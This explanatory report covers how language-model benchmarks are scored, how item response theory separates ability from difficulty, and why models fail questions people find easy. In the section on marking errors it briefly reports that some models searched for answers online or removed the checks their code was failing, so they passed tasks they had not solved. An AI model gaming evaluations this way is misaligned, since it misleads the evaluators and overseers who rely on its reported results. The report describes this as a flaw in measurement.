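# Judging benchmark difficulty and evaluating language models

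## What is a benchmark, and what is its score supposed to show?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on very large amounts of writing, and people use it for many tasks, such as answering questions, writing software and summarising documents. Nobody can list in advance which of these it will do well, so researchers, companies and governments test it. Many of these tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Each question or task is called an item. One well-known benchmark, Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), has about 16,000 multiple-choice items on 57 topics, including anatomy and law (Ananya, *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*). A model's score is the share of items it gets right. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January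 2026 notice from the US standards agency NIST, recommends benchmarks to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but adds that they cannot meet every objective.

People usually read more into a benchmark score than the share of questions a model answered correctly. They take a high score on MMLU as a sign of broad knowledge, and a low score on a set of puzzles as a sign that the model can't reason. Often they judge a model without any benchmark, from a screenshot of one silly mistake or one impressive proof.

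### From prompt to answer

A prompt is the text that a user or a test sends to a model. Software first splits the prompt into tokens, the units that the model processes. A token can be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or a punctuation mark. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, a token in English averages about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. The splits are not always where a reader would expect them. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken* shows the sentence "tiktoken is great!" split into "t", "ik", "token", " is", " great" and "!", with each space attached to the word after it.

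GovTech Singapore's teaching notes, *Tokens*, explain that the model learns statistical relations between tokens in training and uses them to produce the next token. It adds that token to the text and produces another, until the answer is complete. It does nothing else unless someone has given it tools, such as a calculator or a search engine. The choice of token usually involves some chance, so the same prompt can lead to a right answer on one run and a wrong answer on another.

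A model that answers immediately must compute the start of its answer from the question in a single pass. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, cite theoretical work according to which models of the usual design cannot solve many step-by-step problems this way. Writing out intermediate steps eases this limit because the model can use each token it writes to compute the next. A reasoning model is one that its developer has trained to write out such steps before it answers. The training typically starts with worked examples and continues with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. OpenAI calls the tokens in these steps "reasoning tokens" and bills for them as output, although it keeps them out of the visible answer.

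People who run a reasoning model can often set how many of these tokens it may use. Millière and Rathkopf point out that the same model can fail a problem on a small budget and solve it on a larger one. According to *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, developers now use reinforcement learning to improve reasoning in all major general-purpose models. Famous failures from 2023 therefore usually come from a kind of model that few people would now choose for a hard problem.

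### One item, start to finish

A benchmark item might read, "Mira needs 30 pencils for her class and already has 7. The shop sells pencils in packs of 12. How many packs must she buy?" The benchmark stores this question with the correct answer, 2.

A harness, the software that runs the model during a test, adds instructions to the question ("solve the problem and finish with the answer") and perhaps a few solved examples. It sets the token budget and sends the model the full prompt. The model writes that Mira is 23 pencils short, that one pack gives her 12 and two give her 24, and that she must buy 2. The harness passes this text to a grader, in this case a few lines of code that pick out the last number and compare it with the stored answer. The two match, so the item counts as correct.

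*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, calls each attempt of this kind a trial. Anthropic runs several trials per item because outputs vary. Suppose that on some trials the model ends with "She must buy 2 packs (24 pencils)." The last number is now 24, so the grader marks the answer wrong. If this happens on two trials out of five, the model scores 60% on an item that it solved every time. Someone who sees only the scores cannot distinguish this model from one that gets the arithmetic wrong on two trials out of five.

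Longer tasks work the same way but have more parts. If the task is to book a flight, the harness also supplies the booking software, and a good grader checks whether the reservation exists in the database instead of relying on the model's final message.

### Performance and capability

A student who cheats may pass an exam, while one who knows the material may panic and fail. Millière and Rathkopf use this example to introduce the distinction between performance and capability, which in cognitive science comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky. Performance is what a test-taker does on a given test under given conditions. Capability, which Chomsky called "competence", is what the test-taker can do under suitable conditions. Millière and Rathkopf define a model's competence as the computational capacity to meet a task's standard of success under ideal conditions, which avoids having to settle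 first whether a model "knows" things as a student does.

A model whose training data included the exam paper and its answers resembles the student who cheated, whether or not anybody intended it. A model that runs out of tokens halfway through a sound solution could resemble the nervous student. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a subtler example, a test of whether a model can keep track of another person's false belief. A model that hasn't been trained to follow instructions may be unable to answer in the format the test requires, yet still assign a higher probability to the right continuation of the story than to the wrong one.

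Evaluators can disagree about what counts as "suitable conditions". A calculator, for example, is reasonable help in a test of planning but ruins a test of arithmetic. Evaluators try out prompts, examples, tools and token budgets to find good conditions, a process they call elicitation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, warns in its guidance *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that too little elicitation leaves a real ability hidden, while fitting the prompts too closely to the test items inflates the estimate. To avoid inflated estimates, it tells evaluators to tune their prompts on one set of items and report results on another.

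### Two inferences and what they assume

Much public argument about language models rests on two inferences from performance to capability:

- It failed an easy item, so it lacks the ability.
- It passed a hard item, so it has the ability.

The labels "easy" and "hard" have to be true for the model being tested. Item difficulty is how often a stated population of test-takers fails an item, so it has no value until someone names the population. Anyone who calls the pencil problem easy has people in mind, perhaps ten-year-olds. The model does not belong to that population, and only measurement can show how closely an item's difficulty for the model matches its difficulty for those people.

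Next, the result must depend only on whether the model has the ability. A model that has it can still fail because it misreads an instruction or runs out of tokens, and a model that lacks it can succeed through a lucky guess or a clue in the wording. Ananya describes such clues in the Winograd Schema Challenge, an older test of common sense in which a model has to work out what a pronoun refers to. In one example, a tree falls through a roof and the owner needs to get "it" repaired, and the model has to decide whether "it" is the roof or the tree. Writers mention repairing roofs far more often than repairing trees, so word statistics alone favour the right answer. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues gave the model RoBERTa nonsensical versions of these sentences, which people could not be expected to answer. RoBERTa still chose correctly at least 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

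The item also has to be new to the model, which matters mainly when we draw conclusions from the model's success. The AI Snake Oil newsletter post *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* describes Horace He's check of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, on problems from the programming site Codeforces. GPT-4, whose training data ended in September 2021, solved all ten easy problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones in the same category.

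Finally, the marking has to be right. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking item because it had found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution. When a strong model scores 0% over many trials of one item, the company's engineers suspect the item before the model. Marking errors can also favour a model. The guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists models that searched for the answers online, or removed the checks their code was failing, and so scored well on tasks they had not solved.

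### Why a few questions are enough for people

Even if all of that holds, we still have to use results on one item, or a few hundred, to infer an ability that covers indefinitely many cases. Teachers make this inference every day, and it works reasonably well with people.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of why a short exam can test whether a person understands a concept. There are countless ways to misunderstand a concept, but people consistently fall into only a few of them. Somebody who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and one well-chosen question will expose the mistake. Let *f\** be the correct interpretation of a concept, which labels every relevant example as valid or invalid, and let *F<sub>h</sub>* be the set of interpretations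 that people can hold. A keystone set is a minimal set of examples such that the only interpretation in *F<sub>h</sub>* that agrees with *f\** on all of them is *f\** itself. An exam built on a keystone set can be short and still be a sound test of people. It is also a sound test of models if the set of interpretations they can hold, *F<sub>l</sub>*, is the same as *F<sub>h</sub>* or lies inside it. If models can misunderstand in ways that no person does, a model can answer every keystone question correctly and still have the concept wrong.

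To see whether this happens, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to use them. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still failed about 40% of the tasks that involved producing or editing an example. It also misclassified a little over a quarter of the examples it was given, compared with the half expected from random guessing. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may well do better. Even if they do, whether the human shortcut works has to be tested for each model.

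Human abilities also tend to come together, so we can assume that a mathematics olympiad medallist can count pencils. With models, such assumptions are worth checking. The second International AI Safety Report (2026) states that leading systems have achieved gold-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but still fail at some seemingly simple tasks. Researchers disagree about how many of those failures reflect a missing ability and how many result from the way people test the models.

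Test designers have always relied on this human background, usually without mentioning it. They try out questions on a sample of the people the test is for, then use the results to choose and interpret the questions. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, compare using such a test on a model to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a zero would not mean what it means for a person.

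### The bar exam

The most famous case is the bar exam, which law graduates in the United States generally have to pass before practising law. Illinois Tech's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* reported that GPT-4 scored 75%, against a human average of 68%, and placed it in the 90th percentile. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored 50% and was in the 10th percentile.

A percentile depends on who else took the test. In *Re-Evaluating GPT-4’s Bar Exam Performance*, Eric Martínez, a doctoral student at MIT, re-examined the percentile claimed for GPT-4. Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* puts his result below the 70th percentile. Martínez thought it fairer to compare GPT-4 with first-time candidates, or with those who pass if the point is to compare it with actual lawyers. He also disagreed with the original researchers about GPT-4's essays, which Illinois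 Tech described as generally on a par with the good answers that state bars publish. In the New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4’s Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, Martínez says that GPT-4 did particularly badly on the essays compared with practising lawyers, and that essays are closer to a lawyer's daily work.

It is unclear whether GPT-4 had already seen the questions on its bar exam. *Caveat Lector* (2024), a study of language models in legal practice, assumes that GPT-4 had potentially seen every earlier bar question with its answer, and finds no record of a contamination check. An AI Snake Oil post, though generally critical of OpenAI, infers in a note that outside collaborators had prepared a new exam in this one case. Even new questions are only a limited help because, as the same post argues, any two bar questions resemble each other more than they resemble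 the problems clients bring.

The remaining step is to infer from an exam score how well the test-taker would do the job. In *AI is failing ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*, Riemer and Peter (2026) accept this inference for people, because what a student must understand to pass carries over into practice. They hold that a model's score measures only its performance on the test itself. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) calls the inference somewhat dubious even for humans and unfounded for models, which may rely on shortcuts and memorised facts.

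Riemer and Peter are right that a bar exam score doesn't show that a model can do a lawyer's job, but it shows more than "only the test itself". Mancoridis and colleagues, who are critical of exam scores, accept that a model with 95% on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95% on another sample from the same source. Answering unseen bar questions is an ability, though a narrower one than practising law.

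Such results are not much easier to interpret with newer models. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) mixed essays by eight models with those of 42 students on a Thai bar exam and had them all marked blind. The models averaged 13.12 points out of 30 and the students 12.04. Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored 20, one point below the best student, while five of the eight models scored at or below the student median. On average, the models matched or beat the students on the two questions that rewarded applying legal doctrine fairly mechanically. Models that cited only one side of a key legal distinction lost most of their credit.

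## What makes a question hard, and hard for whom?

When a stronger class sits the same exam, more pupils answer each question correctly. A question's failure rate therefore depends on both its difficulty and the ability of the people who attempted it. Exam boards separate the two with item response theory, a family of statistical models. Researchers now apply it to language models too, and some indices that rank those models are based on it.

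### The Rasch model

The simplest member of the family is the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960. It gives every test-taker one number, the ability θ (theta), and every item one number, the difficulty b. The probability that the test-taker answers the item correctly is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

The chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference θ − b. It is 50% when the two are equal. A test-taker with θ = 1 has a 73% chance on an item with b = 0 and a 12% chance on an item with b = 3. For a stronger test-taker with θ = 3, the chances on the same two items are 95% and 50%.

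Analysts can't observe θ or b directly, so they estimate them from a table of right and wrong answers, with a row for each test-taker and a column for each item. A program searches for the values of θ and b that best fit the table. Adding the same amount to every θ and every b would leave the predictions unchanged, so the zero point is a convention. A value of b is therefore meaningful only within its own analysis, where an item with b = 3 is three units harder than an item with b = 0.

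The formula makes the strong assumption that items have the same order of difficulty for every test-taker, whatever their ability. If item A has a lower b than item B, then A is easier for weak and strong test-takers alike.

A language model that solves questions most people fail may have a high ability (θ), in the way that a professor finds a school exam easy. This is consistent with a single scale of difficulty, which fails only if the questions rank differently by difficulty for models than for people.

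### Two items in reverse order

Suppose that 90% of people solve item A and 50% solve item B, while in a group of language models, 50% solve A and 90% solve B. If we treat each group as one typical test-taker, a 90% success rate means that ability θ is 2.2 units above difficulty b, and a 50% success rate means that they are equal. Item B is then 2.2 units harder than A for people and 2.2 units easier for the models. Giving the models a higher or lower θ can't explain this reversal, because it makes both items easier or both harder. The analyst has to give each item two difficulties, one for each population.

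Psychometricians, who study the measurement of mental abilities, call this differential item functioning. An item shows it if equally able test-takers from two groups have different chances of getting the item right. The word "edifice" in an English vocabulary test could be an example, since Spanish speakers know "edificio" and German speakers whose English is just as good have no such help. The clearest case is when the items' order of difficulty reverses between groups, but smaller differences also count. Test makers look for such items and often remove them, because they make the score depend partly on which group somebody belongs to.

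Long before there were language models, Hans Moravec observed in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that computers could match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but not a one-year-old at perception and movement. This is now known as Moravec's paradox. Moravec argued that evolution had worked on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so people do both without noticing any effort, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard. If he is right, how hard a task feels to a person is poor evidence of how hard it is to build a machine that does it. But his examples concern bodies and senses, and a language model learns from human writing, so researchers have to measure whether the paradox extends to written questions.

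### Human labels against thousands of models

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, made the largest comparison of the two orders. They used results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public site that records how thousands of freely available models answered the same benchmarks. They treated each model as a student and fitted a Rasch model to each of six benchmarks, with at least 4,354 models per benchmark. For human difficulty, they used the labels each benchmark provided, such as a question's school grade or an expert's rating of it as easy, medium or hard. They also tested common signs of difficulty, including the length of the question and the number of steps in the solution.

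They compared the orders with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If both difficulties roughly follow a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.3 means that for two items picked at random, the one people find harder is also the one models find harder about 60% of the time. At a correlation of 0.5, this rises to about 67%, compared with 50% by chance.

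Most of the correlations with item difficulty were below 0.3. The number of solution steps had a correlation of 0.49 on GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems, but −0.08 on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Longer answers were associated with harder items on MATH (0.56) and with easier ones on MMLU-Pro, a tougher version of MMLU (−0.28). School levels and expert ratings were weak predictors of which items would be hard for the models.

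Two science questions from the same benchmark illustrate a reversal. One, for third grade, asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. It was among the hardest tenth of the questions for the models, and both Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, two large models from 2024, got it wrong. The other, for eighth grade, asks for a possible harm from damming a river. It was among the easiest tenth for the models, and both Llama and Qwen got it right. If each question had a single b, the ball question would need a lower value than the dam question to fit the school grades, but a higher one to fit the models.

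The difficulty estimates for models look sound. When Kordi and colleagues tested newer models not used in the estimates, accuracy fell steadily from the easiest tenth to the hardest. They also checked the hardest tenth by hand for wrong answer keys, which would make any item look hard, and found too few to matter (five in GSM8K, for example, less than 4% of that tenth). Items of similar difficulty for models also seem to share something that a model can learn through training. When the team trained a model on one tenth of a benchmark, its scores improved most on the neighbouring tenths. The improvement shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, and on some distant tenths the model did worse than before training.

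The study's measures of human difficulty are weak. A grade label records when schools teach a topic, and many eighth-grade questions are easy for eighth-graders. For MATH, the study used only the problems with the highest official difficulty rating, and a narrow range of difficulty tends to lower any correlation. So the study shows convincingly that the usual labels don't predict which questions are hard for models, but comparing models with people requires data on how often people fail.

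### Exam questions with real failure rates

In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) used exams whose difficulty had been measured with real students. Over 300 medical students had tried each item from the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). The team gave the exams to 21 models, from the weak Llama 2 7B to GPT-5, and fitted a Rasch model to the models' own right and wrong answers.

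| Exam | Items | Rank correlation between student and model difficulty | Hardest third for students: share that over 90% of models solved | Easiest third for students: share that most models failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| USMLE (medicine) | 667 | 0.13 | 70.4% | 0.0% |
| Cambridge (English reading) | 793 | 0.31 | 22.1% | 0.4% |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.30 | 25.5% | 0.0% |
| SAT mathematics | 1,385 | 0.39 | 32.2% | 1.3% |

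Li and colleagues take the low correlations as a sign that people and models diverge deeply. In the last column, though, the divergence looks rather one-sided. Almost none of the questions that students found easy were too hard for most models. The mismatch comes mainly from the many questions that students found hard but that were easy for nearly every model, and a high θ is enough to explain those. On the medical exam, over 90% of the models solved three-quarters of the items. With so few failures, it is difficult to rank the items by difficulty for models, and the correlation would be low even if people and models agreed on the order. The SAT data have a different weakness, since they sort the questions into only three levels of difficulty.

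These figures show that most models could usually answer the exam questions that people found easy, even though several of the models were weak for their time. Screenshots of silly mistakes can suggest otherwise, because people share the questions that models fail, whereas exam boards choose questions without models in mind. It would be rash to extend this finding to questions unlike those in exams, because models have seen far fewer of them in training.

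Most of the study by Li and colleagues tests whether a model can estimate how hard students will find a question. The team showed each model the question with its answer and asked for a difficulty rating. The ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.28 with the questions' actual difficulty for students. GPT-4.1 did best with 0.44, and the stronger GPT-5 reached only 0.34. These ratings may matter to a teacher setting a test, but they are a poor guide to which questions the model itself gets wrong. In pairs of one question a model failed and one it solved, the model had rated the failed question harder only 56% of the time on average.

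### Word puzzles

Word puzzles are useful because many models still fail a large share of them, which leaves more to compare. In the *New York Times* Spelling Bee, players get seven letters and look for words of at least four letters that use only those seven and always include the central one. In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, Tuck and Verma (2025) gave seven models the 58 daily puzzles from June and July 2025. They had data on what share of 10,000 human solvers found each of the 2,710 answers.

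The rank correlations between human and model difficulty ranged from 0.28 to 0.42, depending on the model, which corresponds to winning the bet about 59% to 64% of the time. The two strongest models, GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, had the highest correlations. Still, the models nearly always missed some words that most people found. About 91% of solvers found "data", but the models missed it 94% of the time. For "illicit", the figures were 84% and 98%. Tuck and Verma hypothesize that the models favour sequences of letters that are common in ordinary text.

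Both people and models had more trouble finding longer words, but the size of the effect varied widely. People's success rate was lower by a factor of 1.3 on words of seven or more letters than on four-letter words. The factor was 1.5 for the most robust model and over 71 for the weakest. This is differential item functioning without a reversal, meaning that word length affected some solvers more than others but always in the same direction.

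The 94% for "data" is weak evidence about the best models of 2025, let alone those of 2026, because 30 of the 39 settings Tuck and Verma tested used small, open Qwen3 models. In half of those 30, the models had to answer without first writing out their reasoning. The human figures may overstate people's ability, because the newspaper offers hints, such as how many words remain for each starting letter. And a model that leaves a word off its list may have stopped too early, and might well accept the word if somebody suggested it.

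*The Shared Word* (van Noord and Voors, 2026) tests a much more recent model on a Dutch puzzle benchmark. Each puzzle has three clues that lead to a single word, such as a football coach, an alcoholic drink and a lawyer for "advocaat". Nine native speakers divided up the 200 test puzzles so that three people answered each one, and 54% of their answers were right. The table groups the puzzles by how many of the three people solved them and gives the accuracy of two OpenAI models on each group, GPT-4.1 from April 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol from July 2026.

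| People who solved the puzzle | Puzzles | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol, no reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None of 3 | 43 | 31.4% | 46.5% | 72.5% |
| 1 of 3 | 47 | 50.0% | 63.5% | 90.4% |
| 2 of 3 | 53 | 68.6% | 75.8% | 93.4% |
| All 3 | 57 | 78.9% | 87.4% | 95.3% |

In all three columns, accuracy rises with the number of people who solved the puzzle. Sol scored 72.5% even on the puzzles that none of the three people solved, but the Rasch model can account for this. In Rasch units, Sol with maximum reasoning leads GPT-4.1 by 1.8, 2.2, 1.9 and 1.7 in the four groups. We would expect a roughly constant lead like this if the puzzles had the same order of difficulty for both models and Sol were much better at solving them. Van Noord and Voors inspected the 43 puzzles for a special cause of Sol's success and could not find one.

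Three people are also a small sample. If 30% of Dutch speakers can solve a puzzle, there is about a one in three chance that all three people will fail it, so some of the 43 puzzles are probably not very hard for people. Each percentage is an average over at least 43 puzzles, so the grouping could also hide individual puzzles that reverse the pattern. The pattern is less consistent among the weaker models. Mistral 7B, a small model, did worse on the puzzles that two people had solved than on those that nobody had solved.

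Van Noord and Voors also found that both people and models did better on puzzles whose answers were common words (the rank correlations with success were 0.34 for people and 0.45 for models) or had widely read Wikipedia pages. People and models both learn words by encountering them, which may partly explain why their difficulty rankings agree as well as they do.

The last two columns of the table show that even "hard for GPT-5.6 Sol" is an incomplete description. Without reasoning, the same model solved fewer than half of the 43 puzzles.

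### Marking children's answers

Human and model difficulty are least closely related in a different kind of task, marking. Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, combined 890 results from studies in which language models marked schoolchildren's short answers. A question counts as hard to mark if trained human markers often disagree about the score an answer deserves. Hardy found no statistical effect of this difficulty on how well the models' marks matched those of people. Some of the questions that people found easiest to mark were the hardest for the models.

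The 890 results make the finding look firmer than it is, because they all concern the same ten questions. However many models mark each question, we have only ten data points for testing whether questions that are harder for people are also harder for models. We could easily miss a moderate link with so few. Hardy's finding rules out little more than a very tight link between the two difficulties in this task.

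Across these studies, questions that are hard for people tend to be hard for models too. This is clearest in the puzzle studies, which measured human success rates and recorded enough model failures to compare with them. But the correlations, where reported, are mostly below 0.4. At that level, a prediction that the question people find harder will also be harder for a model is wrong more than a third of the time. That is too often to use either kind of difficulty as a substitute for the other.

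### Rating the question instead of the test-takers

One could also replace the human population with a population of models and estimate b from their failures, as Kordi and colleagues did. Those estimates hold only until the population changes, which for models happens every few months. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, object that such estimates depend on which models are in the group. Their alternative, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), rates what a question requires of anybody who tries to solve it. The study appeared as a preprint in March 2025 and, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*, in *Nature* in 2026.

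ADeLe has 18 scales. Eleven cover cognitive demands, such as logical reasoning or working out what other people believe, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two are atypicality, which is how unlikely the question is to have appeared in books, tests or online, and volume, which reflects how long the task takes. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above. Every level has a written description and three sample questions.

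In a well-known test of social understanding, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the test-taker must say where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this question could be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for reasoning about quantities. Ten simple sums that count as correct only if all ten answers are right would score higher on volume than one such sum, but no higher on quantitative reasoning. The scales therefore separate the number of steps from their difficulty, while a failure rate combines them, since a long list of easy steps can produce as many failures as a single difficult step.

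Having people rate thousands of questions on 18 scales would be slow and expensive, so the team had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. To check its ratings, five people rated a sample and agreed on common ratings. GPT-4o's agreement with these averaged 0.86, where 1 would be perfect.

To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues select the questions whose demand on that scale is at least as high as on any other. They plot the model's success rate at each level, fit an S-shaped curve like the one in the Rasch model, and read off the level at which the model succeeds half the time. The calculation uses no other model's results. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science knowledge and answered 62% of the selected questions correctly. Adding enough copies of the level 5 questions would lower its accuracy to below 40%, but its ability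 would still be 4.3 because its success rate at each level would stay the same.

Comparing a model's abilities with a question's demands can suggest why the model fails. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. We would expect the model to fail because its ability on the second scale, 2, is below the demand of 4.

The team trained a small statistical program for each of 15 models to predict how likely the model was to answer a question correctly. Each program based its estimate on the question's 18 ratings and a number for how hard the answer is to guess. The team measured the quality of these predictions with AUROC, which is the probability that the program gave a randomly chosen question the model solved a higher chance of success than a randomly chosen one it failed. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is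 perfect.

The program averaged 0.84 on new questions from tasks it had trained on, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A language model that the team trained to make the same predictions from the text of the questions also reached 0.84 on familiar tasks, but fell to 0.79 on new ones. It needed 300 hours of training on a specialised chip for each model, whereas the program with the ratings needed four seconds on a laptop processor. A model's average score alone doesn't help with these predictions, because it gives every question the same chance of a correct answer. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), by other researchers, uses the ratings to estimate, before a model has written anything, the risk that its answer will be wrong.

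The predictions are useful but far from certain. With an AUROC of 0.75, the program puts one pair in four in the wrong order, and on new benchmarks its accuracy fell most for reasoning models, the most important kind today. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to gaps in their collection of questions, where very hard questions and many combinations of demands are rare. OpenAI's o1, the strongest of the 15 models, solved 84% of the collection and often succeeded even at level 5. Models have improved a great deal since then, so measuring current ones this way will require many questions above that level.

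It is also unclear how independent ADeLe is of human ideas about difficulty. Its scales come partly from research on human psychology, people wrote the descriptions of the levels, and the volume scale uses the time a competent person would need. If a question is hard for models for a reason no psychologist would have thought of, ADeLe may have no scale for it. For example, none of the 18 scales is about spelling, and it is hard to see which of them could be used to predict that a model is likely to miss the word "data".

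ADeLe describes a question without reference to any population of test-takers, but the question's difficulty still depends on who is answering it. Two models with different abilities will fail the same question at different rates, and Zhou and colleagues have to test each new model on thousands of rated questions before they can predict which other questions it will fail.

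## Why do models fail questions that people find easy?

Until fairly recently, even the largest language models answered that the word "strawberry" contains two r's, when it has three. This mistake became the standard example of a failure on an easy question. It is also one of the simplest to explain, because the model never receives the letters that a person reads. Other well-known failures, such as advising someone to walk to a car wash, have different causes.

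### Letters inside tokens

GPT-4's software splits "strawberry" into the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry", as Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026) show in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*. It replaces each token with a number, which the model uses to look up a long list of values called an embedding. Neither the number nor the embedding contains the token's spelling unless the model has learned it in training. To count the r's, the model must have learned that "str" has one, "aw" none and "berry" two, and must then add them up. A person who had heard the word but never seen it written would have a similar problem.

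Spelling is hard to learn this way because a word's split into tokens changes with its capitalization and with what comes before it. Rabe and colleagues counted 22 different tokens in variants of "strawberry" that differ only in capitals, spaces and punctuation. The same letter can also appear in several of a word's tokens. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) gives the example of "unbelievable", which GPT-4o receives as "un", "bel" and "ievable". Counting the e's from these tokens requires knowing that the second contains one and the third contains two.

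Language models miscount letters in words other than "strawberry". *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o had a significant failure rate when counting the r's in 7,790 English words. In *Easy Problems That LLMs Get Wrong*, Williams and Huckle (2024) report that GPT-4 Turbo counted five L's in "LOLLAPALOOZA", which has four.

If missing letters cause these failures, supplying the letters should help. Rabe and colleagues trained two very small models on the same texts in the same order, but in one of them they added information about each token's characters to its embedding. That model counted letters correctly in 27.4% of cases, compared with 12.6% for the other, and correctly named the letter at a given position in 16.2%, compared with 10.3%. Neither model could write a single word backwards, and both tended to write it forwards instead. This suggests that missing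 letters are one cause of the failures, but that a model can still use the letters badly when it has them. A large model might make better use of the same information.

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, tested how well seven models count a letter and a word in short paragraphs, giving each model five tries per paragraph. Six of the seven got the word count right at least once for 95% to 100% of the paragraphs, but the letter count for only 5% to 30%. A paragraph usually contains many more copies of a letter than of a word, and small errors add up over a long count, so tokens can explain only part of this gap. The seventh model, OpenAI's reasoning model o1, scored 100% on both. A reasoning model can write a word out letter by letter, so that each letter becomes its own token, and then count the letters. o1 may have done this. DeepSeek's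 R1 is also a reasoning model but scored 5% on letters, so the ability to reason in writing isn't enough by itself.

*From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, already describes the strawberry failure in the past tense. Rabe and colleagues agree that many models have improved on the question, but found that recent ones still make mistakes on small variants of it. Many web pages now discuss the r's in "strawberry", so a correct answer to that question is weak evidence that a model can count letters.

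### Common and uncommon answers

A model learns from text that people write, and they write some things far more often than others. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted from this that models would do better on tasks that are common online and on questions whose correct answer is a likely piece of text. They expected the likelihood of the question to matter too, but less. Surprisingly, they predicted these effects even for mechanical tasks, where a fixed rule gives the answer and likelihood ought to be irrelevant.

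Decoding a shift cipher is a task of this kind. The cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so a shift of 13 turns "cat" into "png" and a shift of 12 turns it into "omf". Decoding moves each letter back. A few lines of code can do this equally well for either shift, and for normal sentences or gibberish. A shift of 13 is much more common on the internet than a shift of 12.

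The models of 2023 behaved as predicted, but they had no special training in reasoning. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated several of the tests on o1-preview, an early version of o1. The model correctly decoded 92% of the messages whose text was most likely and 47% of those whose text was least likely. The same pattern appeared when it had to decode Pig Latin, reverse a list of words, or swap articles with the words before them. In all four tasks, o1-preview tended to use more reasoning tokens when the answer was unlikely.

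Training in reasoning made a large difference on uncommon tasks. Earlier models were much better at forming an acronym from the first letters of a list of words than from the second letters, but o1-preview scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters. Scores this close to the maximum can hide a difference, so McCoy and colleagues made some of the tasks harder. They had the model sort lists in which every word began with "i", so that it had to compare later letters. On these lists, it was substantially better at alphabetical order, the common task, than at reverse alphabetical order.

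People also find a normal sentence easier to decode than gibberish, because they can guess the end of a word from its beginning. But a careful person with the key can check each letter, and o1-preview had room to do the same, yet it still lost nearly half its accuracy. McCoy and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The model may drift towards likely text while it writes out its steps, or it may prefer lines of reasoning that end in a likely answer. The results are two years old, and today's models may well decode all these messages. Testing whether the effect has gone or is merely hidden would require making the tasks harder again, as McCoy and colleagues did with sorting.

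### Famous puzzles made trivial

Common text should influence a model most when a question closely resembles one that many web pages answer. In the Monty Hall problem, a game-show contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door that has no prize behind it. Switching to the remaining door then wins two times out of three. In Williams and Huckle's version, the host opens no door and only asks whether the contestant would like a different one. The prize is still equally likely to be behind any of the three doors, so switching doesn't help. Claude 3 Opus called this the Monty Hall problem and answered that it is always better to switch. A person who has heard of the problem and reads quickly could easily make the same mistake.

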